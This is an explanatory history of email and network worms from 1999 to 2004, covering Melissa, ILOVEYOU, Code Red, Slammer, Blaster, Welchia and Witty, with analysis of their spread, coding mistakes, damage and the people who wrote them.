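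This verdict is a little too harsh. Spafford himself says that every modern version of Unix had moved its scrambled passwords to a file that ordinary users could not read. Orman adds that firewalls would have made it hard for a worm like Morris's to move between organisations, because they would have blocked the connection it used to fetch the rest of its code. But Spafford thought the internet had become more vulnerable in one respect. In 1988 the variety of operating systems had kept the worm out of at least 90% of machines. By 2003 there was much less variety, and over 95% of reported viruses and worms targeted Microsoft products.

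## Email worms written by lone amateurs, 1999 to 2004

An email worm arrived as an attachment, and the recipient started it by opening the file, often because the message came from someone they knew. The Christmas Tree program had spread this way in 1987, but only among users of IBM mainframes. By 1999 ordinary office computers could run such programs too. An email worm needed no exploit, whereas Robert Morris had to know of flaws in Unix and write code to exploit them before his worm could enter another machine.

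Microsoft's software made it easy for an amateur to write and spread an email worm. Word documents could contain *macros*, small programs that automate repetitive work. Windows also ran *scripts*, short programs stored as readable text, when a user double-clicked them. Both could read the address book in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, and use Outlook to send messages. CNN (2020) reports that Windows had more than 95% of the PC market at the time, that Outlook came bundled with Microsoft Office, and that many companies did not filter incoming mail.

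### Melissa

David Lee Smith of New Jersey released Melissa in March 1999 from a stolen America Online account. The virus was a macro in a Word document that listed passwords for pornographic websites. Macro viruses had existed since 1995, but Securelist's *The Melissa virus struck 6 years ago today* describes Melissa as the first that could also spread by email.

When someone opened an infected Word document and let its macros run, Melissa turned off Word's macro warnings. If it had not already sent mail from that machine, it sent the document to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book the user could read. The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the user's name. Melissa also infected the template that Word used for new documents, so documents the victim wrote afterwards carried the macro too. CERT/CC (1999), the response centre founded after the Morris worm,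 warned that the next person to open one of those documents could unknowingly mail it to others, even if it was confidential.

Melissa's payload was a joke that typed a line about Scrabble from *The Simpsons* into the document if the minute of the hour matched the day of the month, as at 2:26 pm on 26 March. The harm came from the volume of mail. Vatis (1999), in *Melissa Macro Virus*, told Congress about a company whose 500-employee network received 32,000 messages in 45 minutes, or about 12 a second. At 50 messages per infection, 640 infections would produce that many, or fewer if the address books contained mailing lists, because Melissa counted each list as one entry regardless of its size.

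CERT received its first reports of Melissa at about 2 pm on Friday 26 March 1999. The Marine Corps had to halt email between its bases, the Department of Veterans Affairs took its email offline the same day, and Microsoft temporarily shut down its own. At a congressional hearing on 15 April, two witnesses gave different totals, both from CERT. Vatis, who ran the FBI's centre for protecting critical infrastructure, gave 81,285 machines at 233 organisations as of 12 April. GAO's *Information Security* (1999), testimony from the auditing office of the US Congress, put the total at more than 100,000 machines at over 300 organisations by 29 March. Both figures cover only organisations that reported to CERT, so the true number was probably higher.

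Melissa could not run if the user answered "no" when Word asked whether to allow macros, and Vatis said this had saved many computers. Administrators set their mail servers to block messages that matched Melissa, and antivirus companies sent updates. The FBI and CERT published warnings over the weekend, before most people returned to their office email. Vatis thought the warnings had probably limited the damage significantly. He was judging his own centre's work, but GAO also cited media reports that organisations which had trained and warned their staff fared much better than others.

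CERT/CC (1999) did not consider Melissa a worm, because a user had to open the infected document, but it is a worm in the broader sense that Halstead and Righetti use.

### Why 50 messages can be too few

Sending 50 copies from every infected machine does not guarantee an epidemic. Let m be the number of messages each infected machine sends, q the share of recipients who would open the attachment, and s the share of those people whose machines are not yet infected. Each infection then leads on average to

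R = m × q × s

new ones. The worm spreads only while R is above one.

| Messages per infection (m) | Share who would open it (q) | Share of these not yet infected (s) | New infections per infection (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 100% | 2 |
| 50 | 4% | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 1% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1% | 100% | 5 |

If 4% of people would open the attachment, the number of new infections doubles each round at first. The number per round stops growing once half of those people have the worm, because half of the attachments opened are then on machines that already carry it. This can happen within one office long before it happens in the wider world, since colleagues' address books list mostly the same people.

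If only 1% opened it, the worm would fail from the start. A thousand initial infections would lead to 500 more, then 250, and so on, for a total of about 2,000. The worm would still send 100,000 messages, so even a failing worm can be a nuisance. Filters also lower R. If they deleted three quarters of the messages in the first case, R would fall from 2 to 0.5 without anyone becoming more careful.

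In the last row, people are just as cautious, but the worm spreads rapidly because it sends ten times as many messages. ILOVEYOU, released 13 months after Melissa, did not have Melissa's limit of 50 recipients.

R determines whether the worm spreads, but its speed also depends on how soon people read their mail. A round that takes minutes on a working day may take until Monday if the message arrives on a Friday evening. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) gives two reasons ILOVEYOU spread much faster than Melissa: it came during the working week, and it mailed itself to every address.

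### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU began spreading on Thursday 4 May 2000. The message asked the recipient to "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me". The attachment, LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs, was a script, but Windows hid the last three letters by default, so it looked like a harmless text file. According to an alert headed *WARNING*, an organisation's shared address book typically held hundreds or thousands of addresses, including group addresses. The first person to open the attachment could therefore send it to everyone in the organisation, and each colleague who opened it would send it to everyone again.

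The worm also spread through chat rooms, and it searched the victim's drives for pictures, scripts and some other files to replace with copies of itself. Double-clicking what had been a photograph ran the worm again, and if the file was on a shared drive, this could infect a colleague's machine. CERT/CC (2000) warned that recovering the original files might be impossible, because the worm had overwritten them instead of deleting them.

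By 6 pm on the Love Bug's first day, CERT had received over 400 reports covering more than 420,000 machines. By 8 May the total was over 500,000 machines at more than 650 sites. CNN reports over a million within five hours, and BBC News' *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* (2020) says the worm "reportedly" infected 45 million within a day. The BBC figure is about 90 times CERT's, and the article does not explain where it came from. Half a million is the safest figure to rely on, though it is a minimum because many victims never reported to CERT.

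The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 led Britain's House of Commons, Ford and Microsoft to take their mail servers offline. It also reached a US Army mailing list with 50,000 subscribers, and almost every major military base in the country lost email for hours. The Department of Health and Human Services received about three million copies and did not fully restore its email until 9 May. The Veterans Health Administration had received seven million by 10 May, compared with 750,000 during the Melissa outbreak. NASA lost at least 1,000 files, some permanently.

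Geoff White, a journalist who has written a book on cybercrime, argues in Computer Weekly's *Revealed* (2020) that the damage came mainly from organisations sealing off their networks. Many companies went offline to protect themselves, but GAO's interviews with federal agencies suggest that overloaded mail servers and cleanup work also did a great deal of harm.

Official warnings came too late for most agencies. The FBI's centre heard of the ILOVEYOU worm at 5:45 am Washington time, spent two hours trying to confirm the report, and posted an alert at 11 am. Checking first usually made sense, because the antivirus industry found 20 to 30 new viruses a day and most were fairly harmless. Of the 20 agencies GAO asked, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users and only two from the government centre responsible for alerting them. NASA had trouble sending warnings because its email was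 down. Some agencies filtered out every message that mentioned ILOVEYOU, which also blocked the warnings.

As with Melissa, filters and antivirus updates eventually contained the worm. The Departments of Commerce and Justice received many copies but had little to clean up, because their staff distrusted unexpected messages and few people opened them. Every copy of the script contained its readable source code, so antivirus companies could write a remedy quickly, but anyone who received it could also alter it and send out a new version. At least 14 versions appeared, with subjects such as "Mother's Day" and "Joke", and each new subject line could get past filters that looked for the old one. A version headed "VIRUS ALERT!!!" could also overwrite system files.

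Investigators traced the worm to an apartment in Manila and suspected Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old computer science student whose sister lived there. His college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that would steal passwords for internet access. His teacher had written "We don't produce burglars" in the margin. When reporters asked de Guzman whether he might have released the worm by accident, he said it was possible.

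Twenty years later, de Guzman told White that he had written the worm alone, to get passwords for internet access he could not afford. The passwords worked only on Philippine phone lines, so he sent an earlier version to people in the Philippines whom he met in chat rooms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meeting the Author of the #LoveBug* (2020) reports that in spring 2000 he removed the code's restriction to people in Manila and made it mail itself to everyone in the victim's address book. He also renamed the attachment, reasoning that many people wanted love. He sent the first copy of the new version to someone in Singapore and went out drinking with a friend. He learned what had happened when his mother told him that the police were looking for a hacker.

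The rejected thesis and the worm's attempt to install a password stealer both support the motive de Guzman gave. But it doesn't explain why he removed the limit, since he could not have used foreign passwords from home. He also said he had not expected the worm to reach the United States and Europe. He may well not have foreseen the scale, but he sent the first copy abroad, so he can hardly have expected the worm to stay in the Philippines. Removing the limit did not help him get passwords. The Manila company hosting the server that collected them soon took it offline, and he apparently never used any.

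### Anna Kournikova and the toolkit

Unlike de Guzman, who could program, Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from the Dutch town of Sneek, made the Anna Kournikova worm of February 2001 with the Vbs Worm Generator, a free toolkit he had downloaded. The user chose a name, a way of spreading and a payload on a form, and the toolkit wrote the script. A Dutch security consultant quoted in InternetNews' *Why OnTheFly Will Land InTheClink* said of de Wit that "all he did was click 5 buttons." Graham Cluley, who worked for the antivirus company Sophos at the time, writes in *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm* that de Wit had shown very limited programming knowledge.

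The Anna Kournikova worm arrived as an email attachment disguised as a picture of the tennis player. Like the ILOVEYOU worm, it was a script whose file extension Windows could hide, and it mailed itself once to everyone in the victim's address book. It destroyed no files, but it slowed mail servers. CERT/CC (2001) had received reports from more than 100 sites by the evening of 12 February.

Estimates of the Anna Kournikova worm's spread differ even more than those for ILOVEYOU. Antivirus companies claimed that it had reached millions of computers, but US investigators could list only 55 incidents for de Wit's trial. Cluley suspects that many firms did not want to admit publicly that they had been infected. Because the antivirus companies sold protection against such worms, their figure needs more evidence than they gave.

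Antivirus updates and mail filters again helped stop the worm. Microsoft had already released an Outlook update that could keep users from seeing such attachments, so only people who had not installed it were at risk.

Pinsent Masons' *Confession by author of Anna Kournikova virus* reproduces the confession that De Wit posted under the name OnTheFly. He wrote that he had read about research claiming that internet users had learned nothing from ILOVEYOU, and that his worm's spread had proved the claim right. He said he had not wanted to harm anyone, but "it's their own fault they got infected". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, argued instead that the outbreak, much smaller than ILOVEYOU's, suggested that people and offices had become more careful. The Outlook update makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from people's caution.

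The toolkit's author, an Argentinian teenager who called himself [K]Alamar, took it off his website after the outbreak, but he could not take back the copies that people had already downloaded. According to Information Security News, a mailing list, every worm made with it contained his birthday, 26 January. On that date, the Anna Kournikova worm would send its victims to a website.

Other authors had already based dozens of email worms on Melissa's code, but they still had to understand some of it. The Vbs Worm Generator let people who could not write a script release a worm, which meant that far more people could start an outbreak.

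### Mydoom, Netsky and Bagle

Mydoom appeared on 26 January 2004 and soon overtook Sobig.F, a worm from the previous August that had turned infected PCs into relays for spam. Mydoom's attachment had the icon of a text file, and the worm also spread through shared folders on the file-swapping network Kazaa. It opened a *backdoor* that let outsiders secretly control each infected machine.

Estimates of the share of email carrying Mydoom varied, probably because each firm saw different customers' mail. Central Command, an antivirus company, found it in one in nine emails on 27 January, according to Network Computing's *'Mydoom' Possibly The Fastest Spreading Virus Ever* (2004). Its figure later peaked at one in six. MessageLabs, which filtered mail for companies, reported a peak of one in twelve and stopped 1.2 million copies in the first 24 hours, according to Pinsent Masons' *MyDoom is fastest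 spreading virus ever*.

The antivirus company F-Secure estimates that Mydoom generated over 100 million emails on its first day. ITPro's *Timeline* gives F-Secure's estimate of infected computers as 200,000 to 300,000, while Datamation puts it at 450,000 to 500,000. If F-Secure's figures are right, fewer than one message in 300 infected a new machine. Mydoom could still spread because each machine sent so many messages.

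From 1 February, machines infected with Mydoom flooded the website of the SCO Group, a software company in a legal dispute with supporters of the Linux operating system. The site went down, and SCO had to set up another. Cluley guessed that the author sympathised with Linux, but the main evidence was the choice of target, and the worm's backdoor would have been useful to someone with other aims. The first version had a kill switch that was supposed to stop it from spreading on 12 February. F-Secure had released an update to detect the worm about four minutes after issuing its first warning.

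The Netsky and Bagle authors, who wrote two other email worms, then began competing with each other. The Register (2004) counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky between 27 February and 3 March, an average of two a day. Netsky removed Bagle and Mydoom from the machines it infected, though the machines still had Netsky on them, and Mydoom's authors responded with a version that Netsky could not remove. Most reports describe only Netsky as removing its rivals, but Kramarenko (2004), in *Internet*, cites Sophos as saying that versions of Bagle removed Netsky too.

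The authors also put insults in their code. Netsky's author called Bagle "a looser", and Bagle's told Netsky's "dont ruine our bussiness", as eWeek's *Virus Spitfires* (2004) reports. Netsky.D peaked in early March at one email in 19 by MessageLabs' count, according to eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004). MessageLabs had intercepted more than 1.5 million copies. One version of Bagle got past mail filters by hiding in an encrypted file and giving the password in the message. The worm could run only after the recipient opened the file and typed in the password, which people were still willing to do almost four years after ILOVEYOU.

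It is less clear that these authors were lone amateurs. The word "bussiness" in the taunt suggests that Bagle's author was making money, though a taunt is weak evidence. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Worm Writers OneUp Each Other* (2004) suggests that Netsky's authors wanted to keep the email addresses they harvested from rivals. In SC Media's *Bagle, Netsky and MyDoom feud at your expense*, Cluley said that both sides might be launching new versions from thousands of computers they already controlled. That would have left antivirus companies less time to send out an update before the worm spread widely, because a worm that starts on 1,000 machines instead of one skips about ten doublings.

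## Network worms of 2001 to 2004 and the coding mistakes that shaped them

Unlike email worms, network worms did not need anyone to open an attachment. A network worm sent its exploit directly to other computers and infected any reachable machine that had the flaw it targeted.

Most of these worms had no address book to work from, so they tried internet addresses at random. A computer usually produces random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from one number, the *seed*, and calculates each new number from the one before. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the formula and the seed determine which machines a copy of the worm tries. Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Witty all had mistakes in their handling of random numbers.

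### Code Red

The security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. Code Red began using the flaw on 12 July. Each copy ran 100 parallel searches for machines to infect, each generating addresses from its own seed. The seeds were fixed in the code, so every copy went through the same 100 lists of addresses from the beginning.

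This slowed the worm's spread. A machine infected a day after the first would spend its first day on addresses the first had already tried, and it would never catch up. A thousand infected machines covered no more of the internet than one. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that the next version was measured at about 11 tries a second. At that rate, one machine would need over twelve years to try every address.

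The next version appeared on 19 July and differed only in choosing its seeds at random, so each copy searched a different set of addresses. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute. In about 18 minutes, 359,000 copies could together make as many tries as there are addresses. Nobody has identified the author, so it is unclear whether the same person made the correction.

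To measure the outbreak, Moore and colleagues monitored a block of about 17 million mostly unused addresses, 1/256 of the total, along with two smaller networks. Machines have no legitimate reason to contact an unused address, so most that do are misconfigured or searching for victims. A machine trying 11 random addresses a second hits a block of that size every 23 seconds on average, so an infected machine is soon detected. The team counted a machine as infected once it had tried to reach at least two nonexistent web servers.

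The first version was easy to recognise because its fixed seeds produced lists that began with the same 23 addresses in the monitored block. The first three machines to try those addresses were not on any of the worm's lists, so the worm could not have found them. The team concluded that whoever released Code Red had broken into them separately to start the outbreak. Two were in the United States and one was apparently in China, but their locations are weak evidence of where the author lived.

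The team counted addresses, and many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one computer could be counted more than once. Over two weeks in August, the monitors recorded two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. The figure of 359,000 is more reliable because it covers only one day. It could be too low, though, since several infected machines can share one address.

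Code Red put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some websites. It was also supposed to flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th of each month, but SpaceDaily reports that the site's webmaster foiled the attack by changing the server's numeric address. The worm did more harm to some routers, modems and printers that it could not infect. These devices contained small web servers and crashed or restarted when they received the worm's unusual request.

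Many of the infected machines seem to have been office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Their number rose at around 8 am local time and fell as people went home. People are unlikely to patch software they don't know they have. Language may have been another obstacle to patching. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in Britain but only 13% of those in China.

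On 4 August an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began using the same flaw. Seven of every eight addresses it tried were close to its own, because computers in one organisation often run the same software. It also installed a backdoor on every machine it infected. Nimda followed in September and spread in several ways. *Strategies of Computer Worms* (Szor, 2005) lists it as a mass-mailing worm that also infected program files and exploited flaws.

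### Slammer

Slammer began infecting Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about six months after a patch became available. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

Slammer spread so fast because it didn't wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address, which meant waiting for a reply or timing out if no machine was there. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and the database software it attacked accepted such packets without a connection. A copy could send one packet and immediately move to the next address. Early in the outbreak, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, and the fastest one observed tried 26,000.

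Moore and colleagues give Slammer a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. Both figures look more like the average time one copy needed to infect another machine. The team estimated that each copy of Slammer initially infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. At that rate, the standard growth equation gives a doubling time of ln(2) × 8.6, or about 6 seconds. The same correction reduces Code Red's doubling time from 37 minutes to 26. With or without the correction, Slammer's infections doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red's.

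Its author also made mistakes with random numbers. Slammer calculated each new address, x′, from the previous one, x, as

x′ = (214013x + b) mod 2^32

where "mod 2^32" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2^32, the number of possible addresses. If b is odd, the formula goes through every address before it repeats. But the author made an error in converting b to a negative number and then used a wrong instruction that mixed a leftover value from memory into it. As a result, b was always a multiple of 4.

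Multiplying an address by 214013 does not change its remainder when divided by 4, because 214013 itself leaves a remainder of 1. Adding a multiple of 4 does not change the remainder either. Each copy therefore tried only addresses with the same remainder as its starting address, and missed at least three quarters of the internet.

The mistake hardly affected Slammer's overall spread. Each copy seeded its random number generator with the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, so different copies searched different parts of the internet and could together reach all of it. Within its own part, a copy found victims about as often as it would have elsewhere. *Hotspots* (Cooke, Mao and Jahanian, 2006) later confirmed that Slammer's probes favoured some addresses over others.

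The mistake was a bigger problem for researchers trying to measure Slammer's spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that the researchers could not count infections minute by minute because many copies of the worm never tried any of the monitored addresses. Instead, they measured traffic into several networks, including an unused one at the University of Wisconsin, and scaled it up to the whole internet. By this estimate, Slammer was probing addresses over 55 million times a second after about three minutes. The Wisconsin recording was their best source for the early spread, but it failed after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The figure of 75,000 infections comes from the 74,856 infected addresses they saw in the first half hour, and they treat it as a minimum.

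Slammer had no destructive payload, but it disrupted data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and it led airlines to cancel flights. Most of the trouble at an affected organisation came from its own infected machines. One copy sending 4,000 packets a second produced about 13 megabits of traffic a second, more than many sites' connections could carry. Some network equipment also crashed under the load.

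The congestion slowed the worm too, because its copies competed for the same connections. Within an hour, many administrators had blocked its packets, which was easy because few important services used the same port. By then, almost every vulnerable machine was infected, so the blocking eased the congestion but prevented very few infections.

Moore and colleagues found few clues to the identity of the worm's author. The code contained no signature, and researchers never found the first infected machine. The author had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and was a decent but unremarkable programmer.

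### Blaster, Welchia and Sasser

Blaster spread from 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Windows itself, so it could infect ordinary home computers. Microsoft had released a patch on 16 July. Ten days later a researcher published a working exploit, which Blaster's author copied.

Each copy of Blaster picked a starting address, sometimes near its own and sometimes at random, and worked through the following addresses in order. Like Slammer, it seeded its random number generator with the time since the machine had started, in milliseconds. But Blaster ran automatically whenever Windows started, so this time was nearly the same on many machines. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly restarted three generations of PCs and found that they took about 30 seconds to start, with a standard deviation of one second. On such a PC, about 95% of the seeds would fall within a four-second range, which contains only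 4,000 of the 4.3 billion possible values.

The team's sensors recorded far more infected machines at some addresses than at others, and the largest peak matched a seed of 2.3 minutes. This mistake was less serious than Code Red's because a copy that started at a popular address eventually moved on to less popular ones.

Estimates of Blaster's spread vary widely. A monitor covering 1/256 of the internet recorded about 106,000 infected addresses on the busiest day, an antivirus company's service counted over 1.4 million computers, and Microsoft said its removal tool had helped clean eight million in January 2004. Firewalls and private networks can hide infections from outside monitors, but the reasons for the gap remain unclear.

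Blaster also had to guess which version of Windows a target was running, and it chose Windows XP 80% of the time. A wrong guess could crash the service it attacked and force the computer to restart. In eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move*, Marty Lindner of CERT said that many home users had trouble repairing the damage because they could not get enough bandwidth to download the patch.

A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released Welchia, also called Nachi, which entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster, and downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when too many PCs in one organisation tried to download the patch at once, the traffic brought the network down. There was still a reasonable case for such a worm, since many people would never install the patch themselves. A year later, monitors still saw Blaster coming from tens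 of thousands of networks.

CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation systems, so passengers in Vancouver had to queue for manual check-in. The worm also interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps, child support and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

The best-documented case is the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Blaster had not infected this network, so Welchia had no infection to remove. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems, and was about to install it when Welchia brought web services on 50,000 PCs nearly to a standstill.

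Accounts differ on how badly the Welchia worm disrupted the Navy's network. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) quotes the contractor that ran the network, which had a reason to play the incident down, as describing "intermittent problems" with outside connections. Officials pointed out that people could still use the programs on their own computers. In Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), the Navy said that the outbreak affected only the unclassified part of the network and was contained by the next day. On a security mailing list, Weaver (2003), a member of the team that had measured Slammer, cited a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable and called the news the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

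Welchia is the clearest case of an apparently well-meant release that did harm. Its author is unknown, so the evidence of good intentions comes from the code. Welchia removed a rival worm, but such removals are not always meant to help, as with Netsky and Bagle. Installing the patch is better evidence, because it protected the machine against anyone else who wanted to use the flaw. Even a well-meant worm, however, must spread quickly to reach machines before the harmful one does, and the faster it spreads, the more traffic it creates. It also takes away the owners' chance to test a patch first, as the Navy was doing.

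Sasser appeared at the end of April 2004, less than three weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, which was in the part of Windows that handles logins. Sasser had no destructive payload, but its exploit often crashed the login component and made Windows restart, and another copy could then crash the machine again. Britain's coastguard lost its electronic maps and had to use paper ones, and the Finnish bank Sampo temporarily closed its branches.

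### Witty

Witty, released on 19 March 2004, was much smaller than these worms and was meant to destroy data. It infected firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), so its victims had all taken steps to protect themselves. Shannon and Moore (2004) estimate in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. ISS had announced the flaw and released updated software only the day before, so even careful users had almost no time to patch.

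A machine infected with Witty sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, tried to overwrite about 65 kilobytes at a random place on a disk, and then repeated both steps. This eventually crashed many machines, and half of those infected were inactive after twelve hours. Witty could still spread because it did its damage slowly. With 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine had to send about 360,000 packets to find one victim, and it tried to overwrite a disk about 18 times in the process. The worm chose one of eight disk numbers each time, so only one attempt in eight would succeed on a machine with a single disk. Such a machine would lose about two 65-kilobyte blocks of data for every new machine it infected.

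Witty is often regarded as having worked as its author intended, and it mostly did, but Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found a subtle mistake, described in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*. Witty generated numbers with the same kind of formula as Slammer, this time implemented correctly. If it had used each number as an address, it would have tried every address once before repeating any. Instead, it built each address from the first halves of two successive numbers. Textbooks recommend using the first half because it is more random, but joining two halves no longer guarantees that every address comes up.

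Kumar and colleagues calculated the full sequence and found that 10% of addresses never came up, while another 10% came up twice. During the outbreak, the worm took 1,000 seconds to infect half of the victims it would reach within 75 minutes at addresses that came up twice. At addresses that came up once, it had infected only about a third by then. The mistake was easy to miss when reading the code, and it spared roughly a tenth of the potential victims.

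Researchers disagree about whether Witty's author chose the first victims. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines within ten seconds, far too many for a single copy to find by chance. They concluded that the author had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled them. Kumar and colleagues traced most of these early victims to one US military installation and speculated that the author was an ISS insider who knew which customers used the product. They also identified the machine that probably launched the worm, which was running a faulty launch program that could try only a tiny fraction of internet addresses. The machine's own address belonged to a European internet provider, and they passed it to the police.

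Errata Security (2014) offers a different explanation. Some ISS products monitored all the traffic to a large block of addresses, and a packet sent to any address in the block could infect the product monitoring it. A product monitoring 65,000 addresses was 65,000 times as likely to be infected as an ordinary PC. The Army had many such monitors across its networks and managed them through addresses belonging to a single base in Arizona. The worm could therefore have infected them almost at once by chance alone.

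The evidence for this comes from the worm's packets, which Witty padded with leftover data from the infected machine's memory. Each copy passed some of this data on to its descendants, so the data can help trace which copies came from the same source. If the author had started with a hundred machines, there should have been about a hundred different patterns, but Errata Security found only two.

Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected a similar explanation, because many of the early victims began sending the worm before anything had attacked their own address range. But this would be expected if the monitors were watching addresses elsewhere in the Army's network. Chance is the more convincing explanation, although Errata Security did not know how many monitors the Army had or how much of the network each one covered. If chance is the explanation, there is little reason to think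 the worm's author was targeting the Army.

### Which mistakes mattered

Kumar and colleagues write that virtually all large worms had significant bugs. The mistakes in these worms had quite different effects.

| Effect | Worm | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed the spread | Code Red, first version | Every copy used the same seeds |
| Narrowed the spread | Slammer | Each copy could try at most a quarter of the addresses |
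| Narrowed the spread | Blaster | Many copies started from similar seeds |
| Narrowed the spread | Witty | A tenth of the addresses never came up |
| Widened the spread | Code Red, corrected version | The stop date relied on each machine's clock, which was sometimes wrong |
| Caused unwanted damage | Code Red | Its request crashed printers and routers |
| Caused unwanted damage | Slammer | Nothing limited how fast it sent packets |
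| Caused unwanted damage | Blaster and Sasser | Failed or clumsy attacks crashed Windows |
| Caused unwanted damage | Welchia | Too many machines downloaded the patch at once |

Few mistakes helped a worm spread more widely, probably because a random error is more likely to break its search for new machines than to improve it. Even the Morris worm's reinfection rule mainly increased the load on machines already infected. The list is also biased, since a worm with a bad enough mistake would have failed before anyone studied it.

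The mistakes that limited the worms' spread gave only weak protection. Code Red's fixed seeds slowed it for a week, until someone corrected them. Slammer's faulty formula made almost no difference, and Witty still reached about 90% of the addresses. Defenders can't count on such mistakes, although one can stop a worm altogether, as WannaCry's accidental kill switch did in 2017.

The damage from traffic and crashes was much harder to avoid. Slammer overloaded networks without any special effort by its author, and Moore and colleagues expected any similar one-packet worm to do the same unless its author deliberately limited it. Testing on a few machines might not reveal the problem, because a network that easily carries one copy's traffic may fail with twenty.

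These cases broadly support the claim that most of the harm from worms was accidental. Slammer, Welchia and Sasser had no destructive payload, and the best-known deliberate attack, Code Red's flood against the White House website, failed. But Code Red II deliberately opened infected machines to outsiders, Blaster's author wanted to flood Microsoft's update site, and Witty destroyed data. Witty weakens the claim only slightly, because it infected less than a sixth as many machines as Slammer.

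But "accidental" can make the authors sound more innocent than they were. Apart from possibly Welchia's author, they knew they were breaking into other people's computers, even if they did not want cash machines or coastguard maps to fail. Writing a program that sends packets as fast as possible, with no way to stop it, is reckless at best. The authorities caught Sasser's author, but nobody has publicly identified who wrote Code Red, Slammer, the original Blaster, Welchia or Witty, so their motives mostly have to be guessed from the code.

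Witty also suggests that the larger worms, which had no destructive payloads, could easily have carried them. Overwriting a disk took only a small addition to a program that already controlled the machine, and Witty still spread to most of its targets within an hour. Slammer's victims kept their data because its author had not tried to destroy it, and Moore and colleagues thought the worm would probably have been far more harmful with a malicious payload.

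## Who released the worms, and what the courts did

Most worm authors have never explained themselves, and many remain unknown. The evidence about them comes from interviews with virus writers, from the few authors the police found, and from the code. It probably overrepresents people who liked to talk or who hid their identities badly.

### Who they were

Sarah Gordon, a security researcher, spent years corresponding with virus writers. For *The Generic Virus Writer* (Gordon, 1994), she gathered 64 responses: 18 completed questionnaires, 43 interviews and three hostile replies. She asked about parents, friends and work, and whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Psychologists use this dilemma to judge people's moral development from the reasons they give.

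The teenage and student virus writers reasoned roughly as well as others their age. Only the employed adults, the smallest group, fell below the norm. Most of those who had stopped writing viruses had become bored or busy. One 16-year-old had written about twenty viruses, three or four of which had spread to strangers' computers. He considered destructive code unethical and felt "almost sorry for the people who are infected". In her doctoral thesis, Gordon argued that many virus writers did not see what their programs did to real people and would never have caused such trouble face to face.

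Gordon could not check whether respondents had written the viruses they claimed, and her study predates email worms. Still, the worm authors who were later identified were mostly young too. In the six best-known cases up to 2005, only David Smith, a programmer of about 30, was older than 23.

### What they wanted

In their study of AI-enabled worms, Halstead and Righetti tabulate the motives behind 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. They classify a quarter of the worms as clearly financially motivated and say another quarter may have aimed at widespread destruction. They think 12% were meant to prove the author's skill, and they give no motive for 30%.

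Motives are even less clear for the 13 worms released by 2004. Only two are listed without a question mark. Mimail's author wanted money, and a group of Indian hackers released Yaha to retaliate against Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian websites. Six of the other motives are guesses, and no motive is listed for the remaining five worms.

Halstead and Righetti assume that the worms with unknown motives were released to cause destruction or to show off, because those worms offered no obvious way to make money. This is a reasonable guess, but a worm's author may have had a plan to make money that failed or that nobody noticed. Destruction or showing off is also the motive suggested in the table for ILOVEYOU, but Onel de Guzman said in 2020 that he had wanted passwords for internet access.

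The six identified authors generally released their worms on purpose, although de Guzman at first suggested that he might have released his by accident. They often failed to foresee the scale of the effects. Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova worm creator loses appeal* (2002) reports that Jan de Wit, who made the Anna Kournikova worm, told an appeal court that he had posted it "without thinking" of the consequences.

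We can't infer much from these cases about the worm writers who escaped. Smith posted Melissa partly through his own internet account, and Jeffrey Lee Parson's version of Blaster contacted a website registered in his own name. The people who wrote Code Red and Slammer left no such clues. They may have been older, more skilled, more malicious or luckier than those who were caught.

### United States v. Morris

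A US jury convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he appealed. The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included those used by the government or banks, and computers in different states used in the same offence.

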